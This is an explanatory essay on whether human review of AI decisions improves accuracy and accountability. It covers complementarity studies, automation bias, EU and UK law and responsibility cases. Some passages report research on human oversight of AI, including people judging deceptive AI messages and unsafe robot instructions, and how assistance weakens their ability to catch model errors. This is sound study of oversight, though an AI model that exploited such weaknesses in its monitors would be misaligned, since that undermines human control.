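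The United States measures the quality of decisions in its Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) by each state's payment error rate. This is the total amount the state overpays or underpays, as a percentage of all the benefits it issues. From October 2027, states with a rate of 6 per cent or more will have to pay part of the benefits themselves. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated ways of deciding which cases experienced staff should check before payment. In this arrangement, a caseworker makes the initial decision and the AI comments on it, rather than the other way round.

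One method ranks cases by a statistical risk score, which shows that a case is likely to contain an error but not where. Another uses a language model to flag specific discrepancies, such as wages that do not match a payslip. Under the main assumptions, using risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as combining them with AI flags, and the combination kept its advantage under a wide range of other assumptions. Much of this advantage comes from the simulation's assumptions that reviewers take five minutes to check a flag and correct 80 per cent of the real errors they are shown, but without a flag take ten minutes to search one part of a case and succeed half the time. These figures are plausible, but Chohlas-Wood acknowledges that generative AI's effectiveness at finding SNAP errors is largely unproven.

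In the simulation, a check either corrects an error or leaves it in place, which amounts to setting f to zero. Real reviewers would sometimes change a correct payment to a wrong one. The official error rate also counts a $100 underpayment the same as a $100 overpayment, although an underpayment may leave a family short of food.

### Doing better than either alone

Complementarity means that a person and an AI together do better than either does alone. This is a harder test to pass than whether the AI helps the person. An office that already has both officers and a model can apply it by comparing their joint performance with that of each alone.

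*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) applied both tests to 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together, and the experiments provided 370 results in total. To compare results on different scales, the researchers used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

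On average, people with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, with a g of −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). Both can be true because advice from an AI that is stronger than the person can improve the person's performance without raising it to the AI's level.

The results behind this average differed by type of task. When participants had to choose from a fixed set of options, as a benefits officer does, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.27. When they created something open-ended, such as text or an image, the combination did better by 0.19. That gain comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work includes routine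 parts that an AI can fill in while a person supplies the ideas. In most of the decision experiments, by contrast, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

The result also depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Combinations gained 0.46 over the better party when people outperformed the AI, and lost 0.54 when the AI outperformed people. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same interface for different tasks, with an AI that was 73 per cent accurate. People identified birds correctly 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. They were right about fake hotel reviews only 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone.

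The formula implies that people must have corrected at least 63 per cent of the AI's mistakes on the birds to raise accuracy from 73 to 90 per cent. On the hotel reviews, where accuracy fell from 73 to 69 per cent, they must have changed at least 5 per cent of its correct answers to wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. If so, reviewers help an office least on the tasks where its model outperforms people most.

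### How far the 2024 result holds

The experiments Vaccaro and colleagues analysed may not represent workplaces well. The researchers had to exclude tasks that a person or an AI could not do alone, and the results varied so widely that the average poorly predicts the results in any particular office. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect in either direction.

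Participants also had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the analysis and found that the typical study had one session, about 30 trials and no practice. Only ten included conditions in which participants found out whether each answer was right. People and AI together tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone in those conditions, and slightly worse without feedback. The evidence for this difference is tentative, and because no study varied feedback experimentally, other differences between the studies could explain it.

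Newer AI systems have not removed the shortfall. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of people or AI did better alone (g = −0.35). The second figure rests on only 171 results, because most experiments did not test the AI alone. Removing the most unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20. The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work, although a separate AI auditor found no incorrect averages, spreads or sample sizes in the results extracted from the 30 papers it examined.

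The update also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, which fits the researchers' earlier suggestion about creative work. This comparison was exploratory, and the experiments that divided the work may also differ from the others in other ways.

Medicine shows the same gap between the two tests. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76 per cent for physicians who could use a language model and 74 per cent for those who could not, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled studies of this kind and found that clinicians with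 AI did not always outperform AI alone.

Results from courts are more encouraging. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant for people who check requests for default judgments, in which a court rules against someone who has not responded to a claim. Reviewers who used the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and about a quarter faster than those who did not. These gains are over people working alone, which is the easier of the two tests.

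### Opportunity and risk

A combined score can be poor because people have little to add to the AI, or because the arrangement loses their useful corrections. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured these two causes separately, using tasks related to the oversight of AI. Some tasks involved judging whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive, and others whether a household robot should refuse an instruction. The study recruited 416 people online, who gave 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items from eight datasets. Three people answered each item in each condition, and the researchers took the most common answer as the human one.

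Without assistance, people were right on 62.5 per cent of items. The AI, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right on 65.3 per cent. Although their scores were close, they often made different mistakes:

| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

Shi and colleagues call the 12.7 per cent of items that people got right and the AI got wrong the "opportunity", because using the human answer there would correct an error. They call the 15.5 per cent that people got wrong and the AI got right the "risk", because using the human answer there would introduce one. Someone who always chose the right answer when either source had it would score 78.0 per cent, which is the AI's 65.3 per cent plus the 12.7. Someone who always chose the human answer would score 62.5 per cent, 2.8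 points below the AI, because they would gain 12.7 points and lose 15.5.

For a reviewer who ignores the AI and always substitutes their own answer, the opportunity and the risk correspond to (1 − a)d and af, the two sides of the earlier condition. Such a reviewer would correct 37 per cent of the AI's errors and replace 24 per cent of its correct answers with wrong ones. Real reviewers see the AI's recommendation and usually keep it, so both rates should be lower. Review helps if seeing the recommendation reduces wrongful overrides by more than it reduces corrections.

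Pairing the AI with people was also more useful than pairing it with another AI. Shi and colleagues repeated the comparison with Google's Gemini 3 Flash and found that the two models' errors overlapped more with each other than with people's. Someone who always chose the better of the two models' answers would have been right on 74.9 per cent of the test items, compared with 78.1 to 79.1 per cent when choosing between people's answers and one model's. A second model may be cheaper than a human reviewer, but it's more likely to miss the same errors.

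These figures probably overstate what one reviewer could add in an ordinary office. The researchers looked for tasks on which a model scored below 70 per cent, and the most common reason they rejected a dataset was that models already did too well on it. On one rejected dataset, a model was right 95.8 per cent of the time, leaving at most 4.2 per cent of its answers for a reviewer to correct. The human answers also came from groups of three. On a dataset about cultural knowledge, the groups were right 71.0 per cent of the time, but individuals were right only 60.2 per cent of the time.

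The AI had a larger lead in an earlier study by an overlapping team, *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026). The model scored 68.9 per cent and people scored 49.9 per cent. The opportunity was only 8.9 per cent, and the risk, by subtraction, was about 28 per cent. Routing items to whichever source seemed more reliable raised accuracy by just 0.4 percentage points.

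### Why the opportunity is hard to use

Shi and colleagues tried two ways of helping people judge the items. In one, Sonnet showed its three most likely answers in random order, each with a short rationale. In the other, Gemini divided the item into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5 per cent without assistance to 61.7 per cent with Sonnet's suggestions and 64.5 per cent with Gemini's smaller questions. But people became much less likely to be right when the model was wrong. Their accuracy fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent on items that Sonnet got wrong by itself, and from 36.2 to 21.8 per cent on items that Gemini got wrong. On items that the models got right, people's accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points with Sonnet and 11.5 with Gemini, which offset most or all of the loss.

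When people saw Sonnet's suggestions, the share of items that they got right and Sonnet got wrong fell from 12.7 to about 7 per cent. Even someone who always picked the correct answer when either Sonnet or the person had it would then be right only about 72 per cent of the time, compared with 78.0 per cent when people worked without assistance. An office that looked only at its officers' average accuracy would hardly notice this loss.

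Two patterns may help explain this result. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but the right one was on the list, people seldom picked the right one. On a dataset about deception, they did so in 11 per cent of the cases where they chose from the list. With Gemini, people often had little left to do, since it had already filled in 96 per cent of the smaller answers on the cultural questions.

This comparison is observational. The researchers collected the data for each condition in a separate study, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random, so the groups may have differed. Each kind of assistance also used a different model, and on two datasets the assistants could not search the web, although the comparison models could. Still, the drop appeared with both kinds of assistance and resembles the results of the automation bias experiments, including the one in which Schlicker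 and colleagues' participants failed to notice a failing system.

In one case, people assisted by a model did slightly better than either did alone. On the test items, people who worked through Gemini's smaller questions were right 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 64.9 per cent for Gemini alone and 64.6 per cent for people alone. But Sonnet scored 67.0 per cent on the same items, so anyone with access to both models would have done slightly better by using Sonnet alone.

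The researchers also tried routing, which means choosing between the human and AI answers after collecting both. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, calibration method and human-model pairing. For each combination, they used the routing policy that performed best on the test items, which favours routing because nobody could know the best policy in advance. Routing still averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the human or AI alone.

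Routing failed largely because confidence was a weak guide to accuracy. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. On the household-robot tasks, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times out of five to 39 unsafe instructions that people had correctly refused. A policy of choosing the more consistent source therefore kept Sonnet's answer each time. Calibration did not fix this, because it can make the stated probabilities more accurate on average without separating right answers from wrong ones any better.

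One form of AI assistance has helped people without making them worse at correcting the AI's errors. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues had people check facts using search results and evidence gathered by an AI, but did not show them its verdict. On items that the AI got right, people's accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent with this assistance. On items that it got wrong, the change from 61.5 to 64.0 per cent was not significant. In a benefits office, this would mean showing the officer the bank statement with the March payment marked, but not the AI's verdict of "refuse".

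### What accuracy leaves out

Human review can make decisions more accurate but less consistent. Suppose a model wrongly refuses 40 applicants from the employer that paid late, and officers correct 40 per cent of these refusals. Sixteen applicants get their money and 24 with the same facts do not, depending on which officer opened the file. Without review, the office would have wrongly refused all 40, and the pattern might have been easier to spot. The 16 corrections are still worth having, but the office should use them to find the other 24 applicants.

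Average accuracy is also a poor measure of rare, severe errors. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that keeping people involved in radiology or bail decisions may be right even when AI is more accurate on average, if people reduce the number of very harmful mistakes. They recommend measures that include the expected harm from each kind of error. The MASAI breast screening trial similarly counted the cancers that screening missed as well as those it found.

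Each case needs its own test of whether people catch the severe errors. On one group of household-robot tasks in Shi and colleagues' study, people without assistance correctly refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that people accepted. People were also overcautious, refusing 15 safe instructions that Sonnet correctly accepted. If an unsafe action is much worse than an unnecessary refusal, these results are a good reason to keep human review. But assistance weakened people's judgement on the most detailed unsafe plans, where errors mattered most. Their accuracy fell from 89.7 per cent without assistance to 81.2 per cent with Sonnet's suggestions and 84.9 per cent with Gemini's smaller questions.

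Review can also be unfair to particular groups without changing overall accuracy much. Suppose that 200 of the office's 1,000 applicants are self-employed and that the model is 90 per cent accurate both for them and for everyone else. Officers correct 40 per cent of its errors in each group. They also wrongly overturn 45 correct recommendations, 30 of them for self-employed applicants, whose accounts they find suspicious. Overall accuracy falls only from 90 to 89.5 per cent, but it falls to 79 per cent for the self-employed and rises to 92 per cent for everyone else.

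AI advice can make such differences worse. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a score did not make people's decisions more accurate and, in some conditions, widened the racial disparity in them. An office therefore needs to measure d and f for each group of applicants, which takes many more files with known right answers than measuring them for the whole office.

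Some tasks have no agreed answer. If officers disagree about whether February's wages count as March income, none of them is right or wrong until the office settles the rule. Xu and colleagues note that many judgements about AI systems also lack an agreed answer, such as whether a model's behaviour fits human values. Researchers can still assign a "correct" answer, but accuracy then measures agreement with whoever supplied it.

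One item in Shi and colleagues' study shows the difficulty. A user had asked whether music could have bad effects on hormones, and raters chose the better of two replies that made the same four points. One reply ended with a question about whether these resembled what the user had seen in a film. The user preferred that reply, so it counted as correct, and all three unassisted raters chose it. Both models chose the other reply, and Sonnet's rationale described the film question as out of place. Every assisted rater agreed with the models and was marked wrong, but none of the raters had seen the earlier conversation, which might have explained the mention of a film.

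## What human review does for responsibility and legal rights

An office cannot justify human review by accuracy alone if its officers correct 40 of the model's mistakes and make 45 new ones. It may still be right to keep the officers, because someone who loses an income can reasonably ask for more than a decision that was probably correct.

A refused applicant can ask that someone answer for the decision, and an officer who signed the refusal carelessly may face discipline. Iyad Rahwan, in *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017), counts this accountability among the main functions of a person in the loop, because the public can trust that somebody will bear the consequences of a mistake and so has a reason to avoid it. The applicant can also appeal to an officer and raise facts that the form had no space for. An officer can also show mercy. If an applicant missed the deadline by a day because of a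 funeral, a model that refuses the application has made no error, but an officer can accept it if the law gives officers discretion over late applications.

These jobs may not need a person. The office could pay compensation for wrong refusals, a second model could hear appeals, and a new rule could excuse bereaved applicants. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) offer a reason for human judgement that would still apply if machines improved. They expect the usual defence, that people catch errors which machines miss, to "wear thin" as technology improves. They rely instead on role-reversibility, the principle that in a democracy, people who make decisions about others should be exposed to the same kind of decision themselves. A juror who convicts someone today could stand trial next year, so the juror judges with a sense of "there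 but for the grace of god", and the verdict becomes a form of self-rule among equals. By this test, courts will be ready for robot jurors once robots can also be defendants. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson do not claim that jury trials arose because of role-reversibility, but they think it is one of the best reasons to keep them.

*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023) adds that role-reversibility encourages mercy, and that mercy cannot be automated even in principle. The second claim is easier to accept if mercy differs from a well-drafted exception. A rule that excuses bereaved applicants entitles them to be excused, whereas an officer who shows them mercy could have refused, and perhaps didn't because they could imagine needing mercy themselves.

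Henderson and Brennan-Marquez call their reason for valuing role-reversibility deontic, meaning that it holds even if machines do better by every measure of results. They would therefore reject the objection that role-reversibility matters only for its effects, such as restraint in people who hold power, and that other safeguards could produce the same effects in an AI judge. The disagreement is over whether having an equal decide is valuable in itself. Role-reversibility is also a matter of degree, since a benefits officer could easily lose a job and need support, but a senior judge is unlikely to stand trial for burglary. Mercy can be unfair, too, because officers may find it easier to imagine themselves in the place of some applicants than of others. In Angelova and colleagues' study, the weaker bail judges gave more weight to race.

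All these reasons hold only if the officer actually decides. An officer who signs without opening the file can take the blame for a refusal, but cannot explain it and has not considered mercy.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Article 14 covers human oversight. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains the current text.

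Paragraph 1 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Paragraph 2 sets the aim, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse. Under paragraph 3, the measures must suit the risks, the context and the system's level of autonomy. The provider (the company that develops the system) can build them in, or identify measures for the deployer (here, the benefits office) to carry out, or do both. Paragraph 4 lists what the system must enable overseers to do:

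| Clause | What the overseer must be able to do | Example in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| 4(a) | Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies | Know that the model misreads late wages, and notice a sudden rise in refusals |
| 4(b) | Remain aware of automation bias | Keep opening bank statements after 40 correct recommendations |
| 4(c) | Interpret the output correctly | Know whether "92 per cent" is the chance that the applicant is ineligible or the quality of the scanned form |
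| 4(d) | Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Approve an applicant whom the model would refuse |
| 4(e) | Intervene, or stop the system safely | Halt all refusals while engineers look for a fault |

Paragraph 4 requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate", and it does not require anyone to use them. An office where officers can override the model but never do might still satisfy clause 4(d).

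Article 14 also doesn't generally require a human in the loop. A person on the loop could be enough if they have the time and means to step in. The exception is paragraph 5, which covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match from such a system until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for police, migration, border and asylum work.

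Other articles provide some of what overseers need. Article 13 requires instructions that state the system's accuracy, known circumstances that could reduce it and, when appropriate, its performance on particular groups of people. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under Articles 12 and 19, the system must keep automatic logs, normally for at least six months. Article 12 requires the logs of remote biometric systems to identify the people who verified a match, but it sets no such minimum for benefits systems. An applicant who wants to know which officer approved a refusal may therefore have to rely on the office's own records.

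Clause 4(b) is unusual for legislation because it names a psychological bias, automation bias, but making people aware of it is a weak remedy. Bad advice still misled physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) criticise the Act for concentrating on providers, when a system's design and the setting where people use it also cause automation bias. For instance, a benefits office can undo the effect of a well-designed screen by allowing only two minutes per file.

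The requirements for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days before that date. According to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include benefits decisions. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers, such as toys and lifts.

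### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA ruling

An older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies to the benefits office. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented.

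The word "solely" suggests that the rule can easily be avoided by putting a person between the computer and the decision. The leading case began when a woman known as OQ was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose her data and erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions about contracts.

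The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the rules on automated decisions would not require SCHUFA, the agency that calculated the score, to explain its scoring, and the bank generally could not explain it because it lacked the information.

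The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. A national law that authorises automated decisions must at least let people obtain human intervention, express their point of view and challenge the decision. A benefits office could therefore automate its refusals if a statute allowed it and applicants could have a person review their case afterwards, but the review would help only applicants who knew to ask for it.

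The court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong. It also did not examine how carefully bank employees considered each application, because it treated the score as the decision and nobody disputed that SCHUFA calculated the score automatically. If the benefits office bought eligibility scores from a company and its officers refused nearly everyone with a low score, the company might be in SCHUFA's position. The ruling is less clear about an office that runs its own model, since the office would then hold the information the applicant needs.

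In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to Article 22, including one that would let companies use the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights group EDRi welcomed the apparent removal of these changes from an early compromise among member states. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' agreed position on 21 October. Negotiations with the European Parliament can start only when its members have agreed their own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing Article 22 applies until the EU adopts a new text.

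### The British test

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the UK version of Article 22. Under the Act, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. The law now allows more automated decisions, with tighter limits on those that use sensitive data such as health records. People must still be able to learn about a significant automated decision, respond to it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

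*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes guidance from the British data protection regulator, which expects a person to weigh up and interpret an AI system's output before applying it to anyone. An officer who only copies the system's "refuse" into a letter would not meet this expectation.

The British test concerns what the person does, whereas the SCHUFA ruling concerns how much the result depends on the score. An officer who reads every file closely may still agree with an excellent model 99 per cent of the time. The officer's involvement is meaningful under the British test, even though the agreement rate resembles the banks'. To prove meaningful involvement, an office would do better to show that its officers can see the bank statements, have time to read them, and catch planted errors.

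### How oversight can protect a faulty system

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that people cannot reliably do what the policies require, so the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable without fixing them. If the public complains that the benefits model refuses too many people, the office can reply that an officer reviews every refusal, and the vendor can reply that the model only makes recommendations. Rahwan had already complained in *Society-in-the-Loop* that the phrase "human in the loop" suggests that an expert's presence solves the problem of regulation, and the charge of "humanwashing" is similar.

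The evidence for Green's first step is strong but not uniform, since child-welfare workers in Allegheny County did resist some of their tool's errors. But Green's conclusion depends only on legislators demanding review without evidence that the reviewers they have in mind will succeed, so it doesn't require every reviewer to fail.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, trace the mistake to what they call the "MABA-MABA trap". The initials come from old engineering lists of what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". A policymaker may notice that an algorithm lacks common sense, add a person to supply it, and expect the strengths of both. But a person and a machine together have problems that neither has alone, such as automation bias. The three lawyers disagree sharply about how useful AI is (Crootof calls one of Price's papers "techno-utopian"), so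 their diagnosis does not depend on distrust of AI.

Crootof and colleagues also point out that lawmakers often fail to decide what role the human reviewer should play. The reviewer might be there to correct errors, justify the decision, protect the dignity of the people it affects, be accountable, slow the process down, or just preserve somebody's job. These roles need different designs. An office might hide the model's recommendation until officers have given their own answer if it wants them to catch errors, or have them spend that time phoning applicants if it wants applicants to feel respected.

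A person who is there to be accountable can become what Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the nearest human operator can absorb the blame for an accident and protect the technology, even if the operator had little control over it. The JOLT Digest, published by Harvard law students, makes a similar point about negligence law and calls such an operator a "liability sponge".

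Chiodo and colleagues' main example is the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car, an Uber test vehicle, in March 2018. An Uber employee sat at the wheel to take over if necessary. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes without needing help. Its sensors detected a woman crossing the road 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software could not recognise a pedestrian outside a crossing and spent 4.1 seconds classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. It first warned the employee 0.2 seconds before the impact, about as fast as a person can react. The employee had been looking down for most of the last six seconds, allegedly at a phone. Uber settled with the victim's family, but prosecutors charged only the employee.

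The employee was partly to blame. But Uber had designed a job that required constant readiness and almost no action, and investigators also criticised the company's safety culture. Punishing only the employee gave Uber little reason to change the job or the culture.

### How much the person can change

Chiodo and colleagues think the law pays too little attention to how much influence the person has. They model the machine as a program that sometimes pauses to consult an "oracle", a device from the theory of computation that supplies an answer from outside the program. Here the oracle is a person. They count a question as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs. The number of real queries then determines the kind of loop:

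| Kind of loop | Real queries | In the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None, though the person can stop the process | The officer can let the refusal go out or block it |
| Endpoint action | One, and the answer becomes the output | The officer sees the model's findings and chooses approval, refusal or a reduced payment |
| Involved interaction | More than one, perhaps with no fixed limit | The model asks which month the wages were for, recalculates, and asks about the next doubtful item |

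In trivial monitoring, a person can stop the program but cannot otherwise change its output. Chiodo and colleagues argue that current law aims at endpoint action and should encourage involved interaction. Involved interaction lets the person notice problems earlier, such as a question about an applicant's religion, and can make decisions manageable. Answering 20 yes-or-no questions is equivalent to choosing one item from a list of 2<sup>20</sup>, or 1,048,576, but only the questions are practical for a person.

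They apply this scheme to the SCHUFA case, saying that the bank slipped from endpoint action into trivial monitoring by applying the score mechanically, and that SCHUFA thereby broke the law. The CJEU did not go that far. It classified the score as a decision but left German judges to determine whether national law authorised it.

More human involvement makes a program's result easier to explain but makes it harder to establish who caused a mistake, according to Chiodo and colleagues. Each real query to the person reveals something about what the program is doing. Suppose an officer answers ten questions from the model, each based on the previous answer, and the model wrongly refuses the applicant. An appeal panel can read the whole exchange but may be unable to tell whether the officer's third answer or the model's fourth question was to blame. The panel could rerun the program with a different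 third answer, but that might lead to questions the officer never had to answer. If the officer had only signed a refusal, the panel would know exactly who approved it but very little about why the model had recommended it.

Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, but their definitions do not prove that it is. It should be slight when the questions concern separate facts that someone can check later. If an officer records February's wages as March income, a log shows the mistake and who made it. The trade-off is more serious when each contribution reshapes the next, as when a developer and an agent spend a day writing software together. A signature can also mislead, because it shows who approved a decision but not whether they had any means of judging it.

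### Rules for the whole arrangement

The critics mostly want to regulate more than the reviewer. Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of human review works. The public could then examine the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. The benefits office would have to measure how many errors its officers catch, and publish the result, before using the model to refuse anyone.

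Crootof and colleagues recommend that lawmakers state which role the person in the loop should play and then regulate the person and machine as one system. Their models are railways, nuclear reactors and medical devices. Rules in these fields can cover the design of controls, the training of operators, the handover between machine and person, and what happens when both fail.

The 2019 fire at Notre-Dame cathedral, another of Chiodo and colleagues' cases, shows why such rules matter. The alarm system sent an employee the word "fire" without the exact location. The employee was working unsupervised on the third day of the job. The guard who went to check climbed to the wrong attic, and more than 30 minutes passed before anyone called the fire brigade. Closer attention from either of them might have helped, but so would a more precise message, a second member of staff or an automatic call to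 the fire brigade.

Courts could also spread liability more widely. Chiodo and colleagues suggest borrowing from British cases about mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Several employers had often exposed the same worker, and doctors could not tell whose asbestos had caused the disease. The courts held employers liable if they had "materially increased the risk", and sometimes divided the damages by length of exposure. An Act of Parliament in 2006 then allowed a worker to recover the full sum from one employer, who could seek contributions from the others. By analogy, an applicant harmed by a wrong refusal could claim against the office that overworked its officers or the company that trained a biased model, without proving which of them caused the refusal.

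The analogy is imperfect. Every employer had exposed workers to the same substance, so courts could compare employers by years of exposure. They have no similar unit for comparing a biased model with a tired officer. Still, the approach would give the office and the company a financial reason to fix what they control, and leave the officer with less of the blame.

In *The Law of AI for Good*, Orly Lobel (2023) challenges the assumption that a person should be involved in the decision at all. Lobel argues that lawmakers compare AI with an ideal when they should compare it with the people who would otherwise decide, who are often slower, less consistent and more biased. Lobel therefore proposes matching the right to a human decision with a right to an automated one where automation does better. On this view, the office whose officers introduce 45 errors while correcting 40 does wrong to the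 45 applicants affected by the new errors, if they were entitled to support.

Lobel's argument is strongest where errors are measurable and officers have no discretion, as in adding up twelve months of wages. It doesn't rebut Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, who want people to decide even if machines become more accurate. The two positions are easier to reconcile if a decision has stages. The office could automate approvals, which applicants seldom need anyone to justify, and require an officer for refusals. It could also automate the first decision and have a person hear every appeal, although many people who are wrongly refused never appeal.

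### The strike on a school in Minab

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 produced a graver dispute about responsibility. Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). The Pentagon had released no findings by 26 November.

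Palantir and the officials could both be right. Software might accurately display an old record that lists a school as a military site, and people might still trust it too much. Each suggested cause would make different people responsible. Outdated intelligence would be the fault of whoever maintained the records, and ignored warnings the fault of whoever received them. Over-reliance might be the fault of the person who approved the target, or of commands who left too little time to check it. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds, but this pace alone does not show that checks were rushed, because many teams may have worked at once and planners may have prepared some targets long before.

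The system reportedly ran Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026). A human who made the final decision might have studied recent images for an hour or approved a list in seconds. The EU's oversight rules would not apply, even to a European army's system, because the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. To assign responsibility, investigators would have to establish who reviewed the target, what that person saw and how long they had.

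## What people and AI learn about each other through review

A review can produce the right decision without helping the officer or the model handle the next case better. Suppose an applicant works in a beach café, earning well in July and almost nothing from November to March. The model compares July's wages with the monthly limit and recommends refusal. The officer knows that the office's rules allow seasonal earnings to be averaged over a year, so she averages them and approves the application. The office's records show the model's recommendation and the officer's decision, but not that the earnings were seasonal.

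The officer still doesn't know whether the model ignores seasons in general or misread only this file, so they can't tell which applications need a closer look tomorrow. The developers who retrain the model get one more case in which "refuse" was wrong, but no explanation of why.

### What counts as mutual understanding

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, use the term "grounding" for the process by which people in conversation establish that they have understood each other. It has two phases. One person presents something, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. In a recorded conversation, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She repeats the last few words as a question, and he confirms them before she answers no. Clark and Brennan argue that until she understood him, he had uttered a question but had not managed to ask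 her anything.

Two people in conversation need to believe they have understood each other well enough "for current purposes". Someone dictating a reference number waits to hear it repeated, whereas a nod is enough for a casual remark. In both cases, people look for positive evidence of understanding rather than assuming it from silence.

By this standard, an officer's click on "agree" is poor evidence. Clark and Brennan distinguish noticing that somebody spoke, hearing the words correctly and understanding what the speaker meant, and the click could reflect any of these. The officer gets even less evidence in return, because the software records an override without showing what will come of it. The officer may not learn that nothing has changed until the next café worker's file arrives.

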